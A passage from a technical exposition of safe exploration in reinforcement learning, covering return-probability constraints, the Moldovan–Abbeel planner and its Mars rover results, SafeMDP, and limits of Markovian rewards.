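E_β[ probability in world P of reaching home, following π_o until T and then π_r ] ≥ δ.

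The recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step, so γ = 0.99 means 99 steps on average before the recall. A fixed recall time also works. The choice of π_r is made outside the average over worlds, so the same return policy must be used in all of them. The agent has to return only if the operator recalls it.

The average probability of return does not separate bad luck from ignorance of the dynamics. At δ = 0.9, a policy meets the constraint if the agent has a 90% chance of returning in every possible world. It also meets the constraint if return is certain in worlds that make up 90% of the belief and impossible in the rest. The two cases are equally risky for one robot, but an operator who sends fifty robots into the same unknown terrain has a 10% chance of losing all of them in the second case.

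### Simpler definitions that fail

A designer cannot always class individual states and actions as safe or unsafe, so forbidding a list of dangerous ones is not enough. In Moldovan and Abbeel's example, neither the first action nor state B can be classed this way, because a safe and an unsafe policy share both. The safe policy meets a safety level of 0.8. The unsafe policy keeps repeating an action c in B. Each repetition has a probability of 0.1 of leading to a state with no exit, so the policy is bound to end there.

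Forbidding c in B would still separate these two policies, but it would also exclude policies that the operator should accept. If nothing else can go wrong, taking c twice has a risk of 19%, which a level of 0.8 permits, while taking it three times has a risk of 27%, which is too high. Whether a policy is acceptable therefore depends on how often the agent takes c, and a list of forbidden pairs cannot express that.

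The example rules out yes-or-no labels, but not additive costs. Suppose the agent knows the dynamics, and let v(x) be the highest probability of getting home from x. A policy is δ-safe exactly when its expected discounted cost is at most 1 − δ, where each step costs (1 − γ)(1 − v(x)), because the recall comes at time t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ. The difficulty comes from chance and from the policy, and would remain if the agent had a perfect model.

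The same formula shows a weakness of the definition, which is that a δ-safe policy can be certain to fail eventually. Suppose the agent reaches B in one step and can always get home from there. The policy that repeats c forever has only a 10% chance of returning on recall when γ = 0.99, but a 95% chance when γ = 0.5, because the recall then usually comes before the accident. The operator therefore needs a realistic recall time.

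Uncertainty about the model causes a different problem. In another of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, one of the two exits from B leads home and the other is a dead end. The agent considers each exit equally likely to be the right one. A return policy exists in both cases, so a planner that finds the best policy for each case separately computes a return probability of 1. The real probability is 0.5, because the agent must pick an exit without knowing which one leads home.

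This example shows that the planner cannot always find the cost of a state by calculating it in each world and then averaging. B's cost is zero in both worlds, so its average is also zero. The flawed recursion for conditional value at risk has a similar error, because it lets the agent choose its action after seeing its opponent's move.

Moldovan and Abbeel's remaining example shows that replacing the worlds with their average dynamics does not work either. A door either always opens or is permanently jammed, with equal probability. In the average model, each push opens the door with probability 0.5, so a robot that keeps pushing eventually gets out. In reality, either the first push works or none does, so the robot gets out with probability 0.5.

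The costs still add up in this example, but the transition probabilities no longer depend only on the current state and action, since one failed push shows that all later ones will fail. The flow equations for the average model therefore give the wrong visit counts. Adding the agent's current belief to the state would fix this but make the state space much larger. Both this problem and the problem of the two exits disappear when only one world is possible.

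### Why checking a policy is hard

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. Their proof uses 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of truth values to variables makes a logical formula true. The formula consists of clauses with three terms each, where a term is a variable or its negation, and it is true when every clause contains at least one true term. In the MDP, the way home passes through one state per clause. At each of these states, the agent picks one of the clause's three terms and can move on only if that term is true. Under the agent's belief, all assignments are equally likely. A route home that works under at least one assignment exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

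The proof shows only that it is hard to check whether a given outbound policy is safe. Some safe policy always exists in this MDP, because the agent can stay at home. But a planner still has no fast general method for telling which of its candidate policies are safe.

The same variable can appear in many clauses, so what is true in one state affects the others. A designer cannot simply assume these links away. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that safe exploration usually depends on them, since the agent has to learn about a place before going there. In an earlier 2011 workshop paper, they note that the problem reduces to a linear program when the transition probabilities are known.

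### Back to a sum of costs

To make planning feasible, Moldovan and Abbeel replace the requirement with a stricter one that is additive. They use the average transition probabilities p = E_β[P] after all, but add a correction for each uncertain action:

σ(x, a) = Σ E_β[ min(0, P(y | x, a) − p(y | x, a)) ],

where the sum runs over next states y. Their theorem covers any reward whose expected total lies between 0 and 1 in every world, from every state and under every policy. The probability of getting home is such a total. The theorem states that the expected total in the average model, with σ added at every step, is never above the true expected total under the belief.

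In the conference version, Moldovan and Abbeel print max instead of min in the theorem, although the algorithm in the same paper has min. The proof in the full version settles the matter. It first derives the exact correction for a given policy,

Σ E_β[ (P(y | x, a) − p(y | x, a)) V_P(y) ],

where V_P(y) is the expected total from y in world P. Because V_P(y) is between 0 and 1, each product is at least min(0, P − p). Replacing the products by these minima can only lower the result, which is what a lower bound needs. The correction must therefore be zero or negative, and the full version has min in both places.

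The door example confirms this. For one push, σ is −0.5, and the expected number of pushes to open the door in the average model is 2. The lower bound on the probability of getting out is therefore 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, below the true value of 0.5. With max, the bound would be 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, which is impossible for a probability. The exact correction is −0.25 per push, which gives 0.5. The bound uses twice that correction because it counts every shortfall in probability in full and ignores the matching surplus elsewhere.

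The planner then solves two problems in turn:

1. An ordinary MDP for the return. The agent earns 1 on reaching home and σ(x, a) for each action before that. The solution gives the return policy and a lower bound v(x) on the probability of getting home from x.
2. A constrained MDP for the exploration. The agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for visiting poorly known places, subject to

E[ Σ γᵗ ( (1 − γ)(1 − v(xₜ)) − γσ(xₜ, aₜ) ) ] ≤ 1 − δ.

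This is an expected-cost limit, so the linear program over occupation measures solves it. The agent incurs one cost for being in places from which return is doubtful and another for taking actions with uncertain outcomes. The optimal policy may randomize, which sometimes made the agent wander aimlessly in the experiments. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore let the agent take the safest of the proposed actions.

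After each step the agent updates its belief and solves both problems again, with its current state as the new home. If δ = 1, the agent can always return to its original home by going back through each earlier home in turn. If δ is below 1, this guarantee weakens with every step, as it does for any limit that applies to each step separately. For example, if every step carried the full 2% risk of failure that δ = 0.98 allows, only 13% of runs would complete 100 steps without a failure.

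### Grid worlds and Mars

Moldovan and Abbeel first tested the method on grids whose squares have random heights from 1 to 5. The agent can descend any cliff but climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of neighbouring squares. In one map, the true probability of being able to return after a move east was 0.8, because one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the way back. The planner made the move only when δ was 0.6 or less, because the correction doubled the estimated risk. In other maps, the agent rejected a move at first but made it once it had seen enough terrain to know a way back.

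On randomly generated grids of up to 40 by 40 squares, the safe explorer uncovered more of the map than standard explorers, which tended to get stuck. The same happened in a simulation of a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20 m squares. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The table shows the reduction in uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, after 15,000 steps and the mean planning time per step.

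| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

Without the constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. A constraint of 0.98 based on the average dynamics alone did no better, as the door example would suggest. At level 1, the rover could not explore at all. These results from 2012 show that caution can lead to more exploration overall when a trap ends all further learning. They are less informative about which level is best, because Moldovan and Abbeel report only one entropy figure for each level.

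### A threshold at every step

A δ-safe agent may suffer any amount of damage on the way, provided that it can still get home. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, also set a threshold for every state the agent visits. They assume that the agent knows where each action leads, without any chance involved, but not how safe each state is. Each state x has an unknown safety value g(x), which must be at least h. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, starts from a small set of states known to be safe and adds a state only if it meets three conditions:

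- Measurements at a state already in the set, together with a limit on how fast g can change, show that g(x) is at least h.
- The agent can reach x in one step from the set.
- The agent can get from x back to the set through states that also meet the threshold.

The agent models g as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which similar states have similar values. Among the safe states whose measurement might enlarge the set, it picks the one whose value it is least certain about. It then goes there by the shortest safe path, measures g and updates the set. Turchetta and colleagues prove that with high probability the agent never visits a state where g is below the threshold. After a finite number of measurements, it has also found every state that any algorithm could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy.

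SafeMDP can work with a list of safe states because its assumptions exclude Moldovan and Abbeel's counterexamples. Moves are deterministic, so repeating an action does not make it riskier, and the agent can find a way back by graph search because the map is known. If the agent could not tell which of two exits was safe, it would treat both as unsafe and not go to B.

Turchetta and colleagues chose a smaller area for their experiment, 120 by 70 metres, at the same coordinates on Mars. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable terrain in 525 measurements without entering a crater. A version that did not check for a safe way back soon had no safe path to its next target. Another version, without the slope limit, crossed the rim of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. The experiment used narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires, so its safety guarantee applied to each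 measurement separately, not to the whole run.

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) gives a safety guarantee for the whole run when the dynamics are random and unknown. The agent knows which actions are immediately dangerous, but not which ones lead to danger later. It also knows how closely the outcomes of different state-action pairs resemble each other, so it can learn about potentially dangerous pairs by trying harmless ones. With high probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action, and it falls noticeably short of the best safe policy in only a limited number of steps.

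Roderick and colleagues again define safety by a set of state-action pairs. A pair belongs to the set if some policy can return from it to the initial safe set with probability 1 and without danger. A set is enough to define safety here, despite the random dynamics, because the permitted risk is zero. If every possible outcome of every permitted action leaves a permitted action available, the agent can repeat these actions without adding risk. How often a policy takes each action affects safety only when the operator accepts some risk, as with δ below 1. Like a hard budget, the rule excludes every action that has any chance of leading to a trap, however small.

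### What no reward can express

Moldovan and Abbeel's step cost contains v(x), which depends on the transition probabilities of the whole MDP, so a designer cannot write the cost down before knowing those probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove theorems about this kind of limitation in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They define a task as a ranking of all policies. A reward function of state and action expresses the task if its expected discounted sum ranks the policies in the same way.

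One theorem shows that a single reward can express a task combining several expected sums only if some weighted sum of the original rewards ranks policies the same way. A single reward therefore cannot express an expected-cost limit, except in trivial cases. In the two-delivery example with a limit of 1.5, a policy that averages one and a half shortcuts ranks above both a policy that takes none and a policy that takes two. But a mixture of those two policies has the same expected visit counts as the policy that averages one and a half, so under any single reward that policy's value lies between the values of the other two.

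A further theorem shows that if two reward functions rank all conceivable runs in the same way and γ is at least 0.5, the total of one is a positive multiple of the other's total plus a constant. The exponential utility of a reward function's total, which expresses an attitude to risk, therefore cannot be the total of another reward function. Planning with exponential utility is still easy, but it needs the recursion with products.

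Skalse and Abate leave open whether their condition on γ is necessary, but some lower limit on γ is. Suppose γ = 0.1 and three actions earn 0, 1 and 2 under one reward function and 0, 1 and 3 under another. The first step at which two runs differ always decides which has the higher total, because the rewards at that step differ by at least 1 and all later steps, discounted to that step, can offset at most a third. Both functions therefore rank all runs identically, yet neither total is a multiple of the other plus a constant.

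These theorems use a demanding definition of expressing a task. If a reward only has to make the desired policy optimal, one exists for any deterministic stationary policy, such as a reward that subtracts 1 for every departure from it. Skalse and Abate reply that learning algorithms rarely find the exact optimum in complex environments, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. This argument is persuasive for large problems, but less so for a small MDP that a planner can solve exactly. Even in a small MDP, a randomized policy can only tie for the best, as it does with penalties at the optimal multiplier.

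The ability to return is an example of what Skalse and Abate call a modal task, in which the reward depends on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. They write such a reward as a function of the state, the action and the transition function. Substituting a particular transition function gives an ordinary reward that ranks policies the same way in that environment. But no single ordinary reward does so for every transition function, unless the dependence on the transition function doesn't affect the ranking. The proof follows directly from the definitions, and the importance of the result depends on whether a reward for a single environment is enough.

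Skalse and Abate think not, because the designer would have to list every state from which the agent can get home, while reinforcement learning is meant for unknown environments. This objection is weak when the MDP is known, because a planner can then compute v(x) by solving one ordinary MDP. It is serious for a learner, which may be unable to recognise a trap from its observations. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) gives the example of an object that has fallen out of a robot's reach. The observations stop changing, as they also do when an object is resting where it should be.

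Skalse and Abate also sketch a way to learn modal tasks. The agent learns several value functions at once, one for its main task and one for each thing it should remain able to do. For the ability to return, they suggest a reward of 1 for entering the start state, with a discount factor close to 1. They multiply the main reward by an increasing function of the resulting value that is zero where return is impossible. The main rewards must be nonnegative in this example, because multiplying a negative reward by zero would remove the loss and give the agent a reason to enter states from which it cannot return.

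They did not implement the method, but they expect it to converge if the agent tries every option infinitely often. An agent without resets cannot do this in an environment with traps it cannot escape, because the first trap ends its exploration. The method therefore needs a simulator, or someone who can free the agent.

An agent can also consult a mentor who already knows the dangers, as in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), where it transfers what it learns between similar states. Some errors are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. Even so, under standard assumptions for online learning, its total shortfall in reward and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the length of the run, so it asks less and less often.
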